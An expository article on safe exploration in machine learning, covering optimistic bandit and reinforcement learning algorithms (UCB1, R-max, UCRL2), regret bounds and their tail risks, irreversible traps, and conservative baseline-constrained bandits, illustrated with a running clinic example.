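# Safe exploration in learning systems: the dangers of optimism under uncertainty and the conservative alternatives

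## What is exploration, and why are learning algorithms built to be optimistic?

Safe exploration is the machine learning problem of letting a system learn by trial and error without doing unacceptable damage in the meantime. Such a system has to try actions whose results it cannot predict, and some of those results may be bad. Exploration means taking an action partly to learn from the result, and not only for the expected payoff. The opposite is exploitation, which means taking whichever action looks best on the evidence so far.

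Most of the theory of exploration developed around one principle, optimism in the face of uncertainty. Under this principle, a learner that is unsure how good an option is acts as though the option were as good as the data allow. More cautious methods reuse most of the techniques built on optimism, so this section starts with how those techniques work and why people trust them.

### A clinic with four treatments

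Imagine a clinic that sees one patient after another with the same illness. Its standard treatment works for 60% of them, and it has three new treatments that nobody has tested. If the clinic gives everyone the standard treatment, it will never find out whether one of the others is better. If it tries the new treatments, some patients who would have recovered on the standard one will not recover.

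This is close to where the subject began. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, trace the field to a 1933 paper by William Thompson, who was motivated by the problem of choosing a treatment for the next patient in a clinical trial, given how the earlier patients did. The applications that made the field popular came much later and have much lower stakes. They include choosing which advertisement to show a website visitor, routing packets through a network, and deciding which lines of play a Go program should examine.

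The clinic faces a bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine. The learner has $K$ options, called arms, and arm $i$ has an average payoff $\mu_i$ that the learner does not know. In each round the learner picks one arm and sees a payoff drawn at random from that arm. The choice does not affect the arms' later payoffs. If the clinic scores a recovery as 1 and a failure as 0, an arm's average payoff is its success rate. A policy is a rule for choosing what to do in each situation. In a bandit problem, it picks the next arm based on the record of past choices and payoffs.

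To have something to calculate with, let the new treatments work for 70%, 55% and 40% of patients. The clinic does not know these figures. Write $\mu^*$ for the best average payoff (0.70 here) and $\Delta_i = \mu^* - \mu_i$ for the gap between arm $i$ and the best arm. The usual measure of a policy is its regret, the total payoff it loses compared with always playing the best arm. If $T_i(n)$ is the number of times the policy plays arm $i$ in the first $n$ rounds, the expected regret is

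$$R_n = \sum_i \Delta_i \, \mathbb{E}[T_i(n)].$$

Regret is the number of times the learner plays an inferior arm, with each play weighted by how inferior that arm is. A clinic that always gives the standard treatment loses 0.10 recoveries per patient, or 1,000 over 10,000 patients, so its regret grows linearly with the number of patients. The regret of a policy that learns should grow more and more slowly, so that the loss per patient tends to zero.

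Regret is an average over outcomes, and it reflects only the payoffs assigned to them. A treatment that fails harmlessly and one that fails by injuring the patient both score 0, unless someone designs the payoffs to distinguish them.

### Why simply following the evidence fails

If the clinic follows the obvious policy of trying each treatment once and then always giving the one with the best record, it can permanently abandon the best treatment. There is an 18% chance (0.3 × 0.6) that the 70% treatment fails on its first patient while the standard treatment succeeds on its first. The 70% treatment then has an observed success rate of zero, and the standard treatment's rate can never fall that low because it has already had one success. The clinic therefore never gives the 70% treatment again, so it never collects the data that could correct the mistake.

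A crude remedy is to start with a fixed testing phase. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) analyses a policy that tries every arm $N$ times and then commits to the one that did best. With the best choice of $N$, regret over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$, which is slower than linear. But the policy wastes trials, because it tests the 40% treatment as many times as the 70% one even after the results have made the difference clear.

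A better policy must account for how much the clinic knows about each arm, which it can do with confidence bounds. After $n_i$ tries of arm $i$, the learner computes the sample mean $\bar{x}_i$ and an interval around it wide enough to contain the true mean with a stated high probability. The top of the interval is the upper confidence bound, the bottom is the lower confidence bound, and half the width is the confidence radius. For payoffs between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the sample mean is more than $c$ above the true mean to at most $e^{-2 n_i c^2}$, and the same limit applies to being more than $c$ below. The radius shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n_i}$, so halving it takes four times as many patients.

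### The UCB1 rule

The best-known optimistic policy is UCB1, short for upper confidence bound, which comes from Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. It has two steps:

1. Play each arm once.
2. After that, in each round $t$, play the arm with the largest value of
$$\bar{x}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_i}}.$$

The first term reflects the arm's past rewards. The second, the confidence radius, is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as the learner tries the arm and grows very slowly while the learner doesn't. The rule does not use the lower confidence bound.

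Take the clinic at its hundredth patient. Since $2 \ln 100$ is about 9.21, an arm with one try has a bonus of about 3.03, and an arm with fifty tries has a bonus of about 0.43. Suppose the records show thirty recoveries from fifty uses of the standard treatment, and a single use of one new treatment, which failed. The standard treatment scores 0.60 + 0.43 = 1.03. The new one scores 0 + 3.03. UCB1 gives the next patient the treatment that has failed every time, and if it keeps failing, UCB1 keeps giving it until it has failed nine times in a row. Only then does its bonus drop to about 1.02, just under the standard treatment's score. (UCB1 running from the first patient would never let one arm fall so far behind. The clinic would have to inherit such records from somewhere.)

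A bonus of 0.43 after fifty patients may look odd, since an ordinary 95% interval for the same data would be about ±0.14. The bonus is larger because UCB1 uses a confidence level far above 95%. With this bonus, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of error on one side by $t^{-4}$, which is one in a hundred million at $t = 100$. The level is so high because the rule has to work over a very large number of rounds, and one badly misleading interval around the best arm can cause large losses.

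Optimism works because acting on an overestimate corrects it. A learner that overrates a bad treatment uses it, sees it fail, and lowers the estimate. But a learner that underrates a good treatment stops using it and never gets the data that would change its estimate, which is what happened to the clinic that followed its records. An optimistic choice therefore either turns out well, leaving nothing to regret, or disappoints and reduces the uncertainty that prompted it. However, the learner only finds out that a treatment is bad if somebody takes it.

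### How little it loses, on average

Auer and his co-authors turned this intuition into a guarantee, and the proof is short enough to sketch. Suppose that in round $t$ UCB1 plays an inferior arm $i$. Then arm $i$'s score was at least as high as the best arm's score, and that can happen only if at least one of these is true:

- the best arm's sample mean lies below its true mean by at least its bonus;
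- arm $i$'s sample mean lies above its true mean by at least its bonus;
- the gap $\Delta_i$ is smaller than twice arm $i$'s bonus.

If all three were false, arm $i$'s score would be less than $\mu_i$ plus two bonuses. That sum is at most $\mu^*$, which is less than the best arm's score, so UCB1 would have played the best arm.

The third condition expires. Twice the bonus is $2\sqrt{2 \ln t / n_i}$, and once the learner has tried arm $i$ about $8 \ln n / \Delta_i^2$ times, this can no longer exceed the gap at any point in the first $n$ rounds. The other two conditions need freak data. Each has probability at most $t^{-4}$ for any given numbers of tries. Those numbers are themselves random, so the proof adds up over all the possible pairs, of which there are at most $t^2$. That leaves $2/t^2$ per round, and the sum over every round there will ever be is only $\pi^2/3$, or about 3.3. Hence

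$$\mathbb{E}[T_i(n)] \le \frac{8 \ln n}{\Delta_i^2} + 1 + \frac{\pi^2}{3}.$$

Multiplying the expected number of pulls of each inferior arm by its $\Delta_i$ and summing gives the regret, which grows only as the logarithm of $n$. Increasing the number of patients from ten thousand to a hundred million doubles the leading term. The learner doesn't need to know the gaps in advance, only that payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

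Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis*, shows that essentially this argument covers a family of optimistic rules, including ones for noisier payoffs and for arms whose payoffs follow a shared pattern. The argument requires only a radius that holds with high probability and shrinks with repeated tries. The algorithm then tries each poor arm only until the arm's radius falls to a fraction of its gap.

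The guarantee has two weaknesses that matter to anyone running a clinic. The first is that it describes the average run. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that for UCB the chance of a disastrous run, with regret proportional to the number of rounds $n$, shrinks only as a power of $n$, and that policies that don't know $n$ in advance can hardly improve on this.

The bound also becomes useful only after many patients. For the four treatments above, it comes to about 1,480 lost recoveries over 10,000 patients, while never experimenting would lose 1,000. The bound falls below the loss from never experimenting only after roughly 15,400 patients, though by 100,000 it is far lower (about 1,840 against 10,000). The bound is loose, and UCB1 will usually do better. Still, a learner that explores takes losses early in return for later gains, so some designers prefer to require it to match the performance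 of a trusted existing policy while it learns.

### How much exploration nobody can avoid

Could a cleverer policy escape most of this cost? In 1985 the statisticians Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved that there is a floor. Their result applies to any policy that is reasonable everywhere, meaning that on every possible set of success rates it plays each inferior arm less often, in the long run, than any power of $n$. For success-or-failure payoffs, such a policy must in the long run give each inferior arm $i$, on average, at least about

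$$\frac{\ln n}{d(\mu_i, \mu^*)}$$

of the first $n$ rounds, and each of those rounds costs it the gap $\Delta_i$. Here $d$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how fast data tell a success rate of $a$ apart from a success rate of $b$:

$$d(a,b) = a \ln(a/b) + (1-a)\ln\big((1-a)/(1-b)\big).$$

Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's proof compares two worlds. In one, the 40% treatment really is a 40% treatment. In the other, it is slightly better than the best alternative. A policy that has tried the treatment only a few times cannot distinguish the two, so if it gives up too early in the first world, it will also give up in the second, where it would be abandoning the best treatment. It therefore has to keep testing the treatment, and the number of tests must grow with $\ln n$.

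With the clinic's numbers and 10,000 patients, the formula gives about 48 patients on the 40% treatment, 185 on the 55% treatment and 408 on the standard one, which adds up to about 83 lost recoveries. These figures are a rough guide, because the theorem describes the limit as the number of patients grows. The 40% treatment needs the fewest trials because it is the easiest to recognise as worse, while the standard treatment needs the most because 60% and 70% are hard to tell apart in a small sample.

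Later work has closed most of the gap between 83 and 1,480. Auer and colleagues had already offered a second policy, UCB2, which cuts the leading constant by a factor close to sixteen. A variant called KL-UCB replaces the Hoeffding radius with one built from the divergence itself, and it attains the Lai–Robbins rate exactly for success-or-failure payoffs. For payoffs with Gaussian noise, *Refining the Confidence Level for Optimistic Bandit Strategies* (Lattimore, 2018) gives an optimistic rule that achieves the best possible long-run rate and stays within a constant factor of the best possible regret in the worst case. Optimism is therefore about as good as any method can be at limiting regret in a plain bandit problem, which largely explains why it became the default.

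Optimism stops being optimal once one arm can give information about another. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016) proved in *The End of Optimism?* that no algorithm based on optimism reaches the optimal rate in linear bandits, where each arm has known features and the payoff is a weighted sum of those features, with unknown weights. An optimistic learner tries only options that might themselves be the best, so it can miss one that is useful only for what it reveals about the others. For example, a diagnostic procedure might cure nobody but reveal which drug will work. Its payoff is known to be low, so its upper confidence bound is low, and an optimistic learner never chooses it.

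### Two rivals

Epsilon-greedy exploration is the simplest alternative, and many practitioners use it. With probability $1 - \varepsilon$ the learner plays the arm with the best record, and with probability $\varepsilon$ it plays an arm at random. If $\varepsilon$ stays at 0.1, the clinic gives a random treatment to one patient in ten for as long as it operates. This loses about 138 recoveries per 10,000 patients, so regret grows linearly. Auer and colleagues showed that letting $\varepsilon$ fall in proportion to $1/t$ brings regret back to logarithmic growth. Setting that rate, however, requires a lower bound on the gap between the best arm and the second best, which a clinic with untested drugs does not have.

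They also compared the policies on seven sets of success rates with two or ten arms, for 100,000 plays averaged over 100 runs. A perfectly tuned epsilon-greedy policy almost always did best. It lost its lead on some of the ten-armed problems because random exploration tries unpromising arms as often as promising ones. Its performance also dropped quickly when the tuning was wrong. A version of UCB1 that also estimates each arm's variance came close to it in most cases without tuning, although its inventors could not prove a regret bound for it.

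Thompson sampling, the method from the 1933 paper, keeps a probability distribution over each arm's success rate, starting from "all rates equally likely" and updating after each result. In each round the learner draws one random value from every distribution and plays the arm with the highest draw. It explores because an arm with a wide distribution sometimes produces a high draw. In the clinic example, the standard treatment has thirty recoveries from fifty patients and the new one has a single failure. Choosing between the two, Thompson sampling picks the new treatment about 17% of the time, while UCB1 is certain to pick it. After nine straight failures on the new treatment, Thompson sampling's chance of picking it is about one in 3,000. For decades nobody could establish how well the method performed in theory. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe proofs from 2012 that its regret is logarithmic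 and essentially matches the bound for UCB. Lattimore and Szepesvári also proved that it shares optimism's failure on linear bandits.

Epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling explore less aggressively than UCB1 in some situations, but neither gives special weight to how bad an outcome might be. Epsilon-greedy picks its random arm without using past results, and an arm's failures affect Thompson sampling only by lowering the estimated probability that the arm is the best.

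### When actions have consequences

In a bandit problem, one patient's treatment doesn't affect the next patient's condition. Now suppose the clinic treats a chronic illness with monthly visits, and this month's drug affects the patient's condition next month. Researchers model this with a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states (the patient's possible conditions) and a set of actions (the drugs). Each action yields a reward and moves the system to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is now a rule that assigns an action to each state. An episode is one stretch of interaction with a beginning and an end, such as one patient's course of treatment. Reinforcement learning is the study of how to learn good policies from such experience.

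Exploration is harder here because the learner may have to take several steps to reach the situations worth learning about. To learn how a drug works in a rare condition, it must first steer a patient into that condition. The same principle still applies. The learner builds a model that assumes anything poorly known is highly rewarding, then uses that model to plan.

*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) builds optimism directly into a complete model of the MDP. The algorithm marks each state-action pair as known or unknown, and every pair starts as unknown. It models an unknown pair as paying the maximum possible reward, Rmax, and leading to an imaginary state that pays Rmax forever. It then computes the best $T$-step plan in this model and follows it. When it has tried a pair often enough, it replaces these assumptions with the observed frequencies, marks the pair as known and plans again.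 It needs no separate exploration rule, because the high rewards assumed for unknown pairs already lead it to try them.

The guarantee rests on Brafman and Tennenholtz's "implicit explore or exploit" lemma. The fictitious model is at least as rewarding as reality everywhere, so the plan's value in the model is at least the best value achievable in the real world. Model and reality differ only on runs that hit an unknown pair. If the chance of hitting one within $T$ steps is below $\alpha/R_{\max}$, the plan's real value is within $\alpha$ of the best. If the chance is higher, the learner will soon gain information about an unknown pair. So at every stage it is either doing nearly as well as possible or learning at a decent rate, and the number of pairs to learn is limited. Brafman and Tennenholtz conclude that R-max reaches near-optimal average reward in a number of steps polynomial in the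 size of the problem. Textbooks had previously listed this kind of optimism as an ad hoc technique.

A polynomial bound can still be very large. The proof requires at least $(4NT R_{\max}/\varepsilon)^3$ tries of a pair before it counts as known, where $N$ is the number of states and $\varepsilon$ the tolerated error. For ten patient conditions, ten-month plans, rewards of at most 1 and an error of 0.1, that is 64 billion tries of each drug in each condition. Rao and Whiteson add that R-max often performs poorly in practice, because it explores at random in each state until that state's parameters count as known.

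UCRL2, from Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, is closer in spirit to UCB1. It does not sort pairs into known and unknown. It puts confidence bounds around every estimated reward and every set of transition probabilities, which together define a collection of MDPs that are plausible given the data. It then looks for the most favourable MDP in the collection, computes the best policy for it and follows that policy for a while. (Jaksch and colleagues call each such stretch an episode as well, though here it ends when the learner has doubled its count of tries for some state and action, and not when a patient leaves.)

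The algorithm applies optimism when it searches for the favourable MDP. For each action, it shifts as much probability as the confidence bounds allow to the most valuable next state, taking it from the least valuable states first. If a drug has been given to only a few patients and some of them got much worse, the algorithm plans as if that outcome were rarer than the data suggest.

Jaksch and colleagues proved that with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the regret of UCRL2 after $T$ steps is at most

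$$34 \, D S \sqrt{A T \ln (T/\delta)},$$

with $S$ states and $A$ actions. They also proved that for any algorithm there are MDPs on which it must lose at least $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$ on average, so the growth with $\sqrt{T}$ is the right one. As with R-max, the constants are forbidding. For ten states, four actions, $D = 10$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is worse than the trivial one (a learner cannot lose more than 1 per step) until about 1.1 billion steps have gone by.

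The letter $D$ in these formulas is the diameter of the MDP, which is the largest average number of steps that the quickest policy needs to get from one state to another. The bounds depend on $D$ because a learner that tries a poor action may land in a bad region and need up to $D$ steps to get out. If some state has no way back, $D$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. R-max has the same dependence. Brafman and Tennenholtz point out that a learner without prior knowledge can find the right action in a state only if it can return there often enough to compare the alternatives, and they consider their results interesting mainly for problems in which every state can be reached from every other. In the clinic, this would mean that whatever condition a drug leaves a patient in, the other drugs can bring them back.

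## When does optimism become unsafe?

UCRL2's regret guarantee is vacuous if the system can enter a state from which it cannot recover. Regret guarantees also assume that every payoff lies within a known range, and they measure only total or average loss, so one large loss counts the same as many small ones that add up to it. These assumptions are roughly right for a system that chooses advertisements, where a bad choice loses a click, the next visitor arrives as usual, and a poor hour matters little in a good month. In medicine and finance, each assumption can fail, and a remedy for one failure can make another worse.

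### Losses outside the expected range

UCB1 assumes payoffs between 0 and 1. The designer can rescale payoffs that have a different range, but the guarantee scales too. Jaksch and colleagues note that their bound for UCRL2 then grows by a factor of $r_{\max} - r_{\min}$, the difference between the best and worst possible payoffs. If payoffs range from −1,000 to 1, that factor is 1,001, so the theorem still holds but allows losses about a thousand times as large.

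Suppose a learner has a familiar option whose average payoff has confidence bounds of 0.57 and 0.63, and a new option with bounds of −5 and 1. Compared with the familiar option, the new one might gain the learner about 0.4 per round or lose it about 5.6. An optimistic learner compares the upper bounds, 0.63 and 1, and picks the new option. It would do so even if the new option's lower bound were −5,000. A pessimistic learner compares the lower bounds, 0.57 and −5, and picks the familiar option.

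Here the interval at least includes the danger. Now take an arm that pays 1 on 99% of tries and loses 1,000 on the other 1%. Its average payoff is

$$0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 1000 = -9.01,$$

which makes it a terrible choice. Yet the chance of seeing no loss in fifty tries is $0.99^{50}$, or about 60%. In that case the learner has a record of fifty payoffs of exactly 1, with no variation at all, and the arm looks like the best and most predictable one available. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one loss, the learner would have to try the arm 299 times, and on average those tries would include three losses.

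Pessimism does not necessarily help. If the designer wrongly assumed that payoffs lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% lower bound of about 0.83 after fifty clean tries. This is higher than the familiar option's 0.57, so the pessimistic learner picks the dangerous arm too. The information that a loss of 1,000 is possible has to come from some other source. Even with that information, fifty clean tries are compatible at the 95% level with a loss rate of up to 5.8%, which would make the average payoff about −57. Ruling out a negative average would take about 3,000 tries without a loss.

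### Good averages and very bad runs

A policy that loses 1,000 over a million rounds has an average regret of 0.001 per round, whether it loses a little in each round or all 1,000 in one. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) points out that the usual goal in this field therefore permits arbitrarily bad mistakes, as long as the average regret tends to zero.

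A low expected regret can also conceal a few runs that go very badly. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, worked out how likely such runs are for algorithms that reach the Lai–Robbins floor exactly, including KL-UCB and Thompson sampling. They proved that for Gaussian payoffs, and for many other continuous distributions, the regret $R(T)$ after $T$ rounds satisfies

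$$\Pr\big(R(T) > x\big) \approx \frac{1}{x}$$

for large $x$, up to a fixed fraction of $T$. (The approximation concerns the power of $x$ and leaves out slower-growing factors.) A loss ten times as large is only about ten times less likely. The tail could hardly be heavier, because more frequent bad runs would push the average above logarithmic growth.

Success-or-failure payoffs have a somewhat lighter tail. For KL-UCB in the clinic with four treatments, Fan and Glynn's formula gives a power of $\ln(1-0.7)/\ln(1-0.6)$, or about 1.31. The chance that more than $x$ patients receive the standard treatment instead of the best one then falls roughly as $x^{-1.31}$, so it becomes about twenty times smaller when $x$ is ten times larger. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) extended the upper limits on such probabilities to much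 wider classes of payoffs. When only finitely many payoff values are possible, these upper limits match Fan and Glynn's lower limits.

Fan and Glynn found that the bad runs usually come from underrating the best arm rather than overrating a poor one. The best arm has some unlucky results early on, so the algorithm treats it as inferior and rarely plays it. These algorithms play an apparently inferior arm only about $\ln T$ times, so about $\ln T$ unlucky results are enough to sustain the mistake for the whole run. The probability of that falls only as a power of $T$. Overrating a poor arm for the whole run would take a lucky streak whose length is proportional to $T$, and the probability of that falls exponentially in $T$. The bad runs happen because these algorithms explore just enough to do well on average, which is too little to recover from an unlucky start.

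For the same reason, small errors in the designer's assumptions can make failure much more likely. Fan and Glynn tested a version of KL-UCB designed for a variance of 1 in simulations with two Gaussian arms, whose average payoffs were 0.1 and 0. When the true variance was $\sigma^2$, the chance that the worse arm received at least 80% of the plays over $T$ rounds fell roughly as $T^{-1/\sigma^2}$. Ignoring constant factors, that chance at 10,000 rounds is one in 10,000 for a variance of 1 and one in ten for a variance of 4.

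Results that come in streaks have a similar effect. Fan and Glynn calculated the tail for a best arm that succeeds 80% of the time and a runner-up that succeeds 70% of the time. With independent results, the chance of a bad run falls as $x^{-1.34}$. If a success on the best arm instead follows another success 87.5% of the time but follows a failure only 50% of the time, the overall success rate is still 80%, but the chance of a bad run falls only as $x^{-0.58}$, and expected regret is no longer logarithmic. A clinic could see such streaks if several patients in a row received a drug from a faulty batch.

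The remedy is to increase exploration. If the designer increases it in KL-UCB by a factor of $1+b$, the chance of regret above $x$ falls at least as fast as $x^{-(1+b)}$. Expected regret still grows logarithmically, but with a larger multiplier. In simulations with $b$ at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the chance of large regret fell at close to the predicted rates.

The tail still shrinks only as a power of $T$. Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022), in *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk*, proved that a policy with logarithmic expected regret on every problem cannot do fundamentally better. However, they built a much safer policy for cases where worst-case expected regret of about $\sqrt{T}$ is acceptable. Its chance of regret proportional to $T$ falls roughly as $e^{-c\sqrt{T}}$, for some constant $c$. It explores more than UCB at the start and less towards the end.

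Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2023), in *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits*, then mapped out the whole trade-off. If the designer lets expected regret on any given problem grow as $T^\beta$, the best achievable chance of very large regret falls roughly as $e^{-T^\beta}$. Logarithmic regret corresponds to $\beta = 0$, which gives no exponential protection at all. This result applies when the policy knows the number of rounds in advance. Without that knowledge, the chance of regret above $x$ falls only as $e^{-x^\beta}$, which is a weaker limit on moderately large losses. They compare minimising expected regret alone to choosing an investment portfolio for its expected return and ignoring its other risks. (A separate line of research changes the objective itself, for instance by penalising variance, and has many uses in finance.)

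Similar results exist for MDPs. In *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning*, Khodadadian and Moharrami (2025) studied an optimistic algorithm whose exploration bonuses grow with a power of the number of episodes, rather than with its logarithm as in earlier versions. A higher power makes extreme regret less likely but raises their bound on expected regret. They assume that every episode starts from the same state.

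All of these methods reduce the chance that a clinic gives thousands of patients a second-rate treatment, mostly by having it experiment more. More experimenting is the wrong response when a single experiment can do irreparable harm.

### Mistakes with no way back

Plaut and colleagues use "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, from a serious medical error to much larger disasters. They argue that learning by trial and error works only if catastrophe is impossible, and that researchers build this assumption into their models in several ways:

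- In bandit problems, the learner's actions do not affect what it faces later.
- UCRL2 requires that no action have irreversible effects, which is what a finite diameter amounts to.
- Algorithms for episodic problems rely on a reset at the start of each episode.

A clinic can satisfy the bandit assumption and still harm patients. If an experimental drug kills one patient, the next patient's condition is unaffected, so the clinic can go on learning. Its regret guarantee still holds because the death counts as just one more failure.

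If the learner has to live with the consequences of its actions, the guarantee fails outright. Suppose a learner earns 0.6 per step from a familiar action and has never pressed a nearby button. Pressing it might raise the learner's earnings to 1 per step forever, or it might lead to a trap, a state from which good performance is no longer possible, and the learner would earn 0 from then on.

The two worlds produce identical data until the learner presses the button. If it never presses, it loses 0.4 per step in the first world, and if it does, it loses 0.6 per step in the second. Even the best compromise, pressing with probability 0.4, has an expected loss of 0.24 per step in both worlds. So under any policy, regret grows linearly in at least one of them.

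This is why Jaksch and colleagues wrote that a finite diameter "seems necessary" for interesting regret bounds. A large finite diameter is also a problem. According to *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018), regret under UCRL can grow linearly for an opening period whose upper limit increases with the square of the diameter. The paper also proves that, when the diameter may be infinite, no efficient learner without prior knowledge can achieve logarithmic regret. Recent theory, such as *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025), still assumes a finite diameter, which is what "communicating" means in the title.

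### Why an agent might have to try everything

One response is to use a weaker standard than regret. Regret compares the learner with the best policy followed from the start, so falling into a trap counts against it forever. The weaker standard compares the learner with the best policy from its current position. An agent in a trap can meet that standard, because no policy would do better from there.

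This standard is called asymptotic optimality, and Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, showed that even this weaker demand leads to disaster in a dangerous world. Their argument has four premises:

1. The agent cannot rule out any computable environment in advance, meaning any environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. It receives rewards between 0 and 1, and nothing ever resets.
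2. The agent is asymptotically optimal. In every such environment, with probability 1, the expected future reward from its policy approaches the best achievable from where it stands. (A weaker version requires this only on average over time.)
3. The real environment contains no "heaven", a course of action that leads to almost maximal reward forever.
4. Destruction remains accessible. Some recognisable situation keeps recurring, and there is a computable plan that, if the agent starts it in that situation, destroys the agent with at least some fixed probability $\varepsilon$.

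Cohen and colleagues use the first three premises to derive that the agent will carry out every computable plan infinitely often in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. They call this the "Try Everything" lemma.

To see why, suppose the agent carries out some plan four times and never again. A second environment could be identical to the real one until the agent carries out the plan a fifth time, and then give maximal reward forever. This environment is computable, since it is the real one with a counter attached, so the agent must also do well there.

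Because the agent never makes the fifth attempt, its experience is the same in both environments. In the imagined one, it could get maximal reward every time the situation recurs. The reward it can actually expect stays below the maximum, because the real environment has no heaven. The gap between what it could get and what it does get therefore never closes, which contradicts asymptotic optimality. The same reasoning works with five or five hundred attempts in place of four.

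If each attempt at the dangerous plan has at least a probability $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent, the chance of surviving $n$ separate attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. When $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand, the chance of surviving 5,000 attempts is at most about 0.7%, and it tends to zero as the attempts continue. So the agent is destroyed with probability 1, unless destruction becomes inaccessible.

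Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that can no longer destroy itself as "incapacitated". They concede that the word doesn't suit a chess program, but argue that a person or an autopilot in that position would have lost much of its ordinary capacity. This is the most debatable step in their argument, because the mathematics shows only that destruction has become inaccessible, which could also happen if somebody made the agent's surroundings safe.

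The theorem also gives no timescale. It describes what happens eventually, so a system that runs for ten years might come to no harm. It also doesn't apply directly to UCB1 or UCRL2, whose guarantees cover far narrower classes of environments. Cohen and colleagues note that upper confidence bounds have no obvious extension to environments as general as those in the theorem. The agents that do meet the theorem's standard, eventually optimal behaviour in any environment, are mostly theoretical. One example is a version of Thompson sampling that draws a whole model of the world at random and acts on it for a while. The argument is directed at the standard itself, which is dangerous however an agent meets it.

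Researchers usually restrict the first premise to worlds where every state can be reached from every other. Cohen and colleagues warn that this assumption may have misled researchers about how to explore safely, since an algorithm that relies on it may fail catastrophically where it is false. Giving up the third premise would mean arranging almost maximal reward for the agent forever. The agent could then stop exploring, but that would amount to freezing its policy. Removing the means of destruction is reasonable in a simulator or a laboratory, but Plaut and colleagues object that sufficiently general systems will inevitably meet unfamiliar situations once deployed.

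The remaining option is to give up asymptotic optimality, as Cohen and colleagues do. A Bayesian agent that simply maximises its expected discounted reward already lacks this property. In their example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but the agent believes there is a 50% chance that it will always give 0. Each step's reward counts for 90% as much as the previous step's.

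At the start, trying the uncertain action once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the agent tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure that the action will never yield a reward. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops, even though it may be missing a large reward.

Cohen and colleagues think this is reasonable. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and being bothered that he could never find out. They propose an agent that leaves exploration to a trusted mentor and aims to do at least as well as the mentor.

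### Where caution only slows learning

Pessimism is not a good general rule either. At the clinic's hundredth patient, the standard treatment has produced thirty recoveries in fifty uses, so its lower confidence bound under UCB1's radius is 0.60 − 0.43 = 0.17. A treatment the clinic has barely tried has a lower bound of 0, the lowest possible success rate. A purely pessimistic clinic therefore keeps giving the standard treatment and never discovers the better one.

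The same thing can happen to groups. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) includes a mathematical model of "pessimism traps", an idea from philosophy. People who doubt their chances choose modest goals over ambitious ones, so they and others in their position never see evidence that the ambitious goals were within reach. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) studies a related case in which people choose in turn, each learning from those before them and acting for their own immediate benefit. All but a few of them can end up choosing the worse option, and pessimism is one possible cause.

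Optimism is a good policy when a loss is small compared with what the learner can later gain from the information. For the earlier option with bounds of −5 and 1, we can assume for simplicity that the average payoff is one of those two extremes and that a single try reveals which. The learner loses about 5.6 once if the option is bad, and gains about 0.4 in every later round if it is good. If the odds are even, the expected gain makes up for the expected loss after 14 rounds. If there is only a 1% chance that the option is good, this takes about 1,400 rounds, which a busy website gets through quickly.

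The calculation changes if the first try permanently commits the learner to the option. A bad option then loses the learner 5.6 in every later round as well, so having more rounds left no longer makes trying it more worthwhile. The gamble has a positive expected payoff only if the chance that the option is good exceeds 5.6/6.0, or about 93%.

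## How can a learner avoid falling below a known baseline?

The clinic knows before it starts experimenting that its standard treatment works for 60% of patients. UCB1 doesn't use this fact. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) uses this kind of knowledge to limit exploration. Its example is a company that wants to test new designs for its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point, because it needs the cash to operate.

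The company's current website is its baseline policy, meaning an existing way of acting whose performance the designer trusts, though it may not be the best. Write $\mu_0$ for the baseline's average payoff and $\alpha$ for the fraction of it that the designer is willing to give up. The conservative constraint requires that, at every time $t$,

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} \mu_{I_s} \ge (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\, t,$$

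where $I_s$ is the arm that the learner plays in round $s$. For the clinic with $\alpha = 0.1$, the expected number of recoveries among the first $t$ patients must be at least $0.54t$.

Because the constraint applies at every $t$, the clinic can't lose heavily in its first year and make up for it later. It concerns expected payoffs, so an unlucky run of patients does not count as a violation. (Other versions, such as *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020), apply the limit to the payoffs that the learner actually receives.)

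### Saving up for experiments

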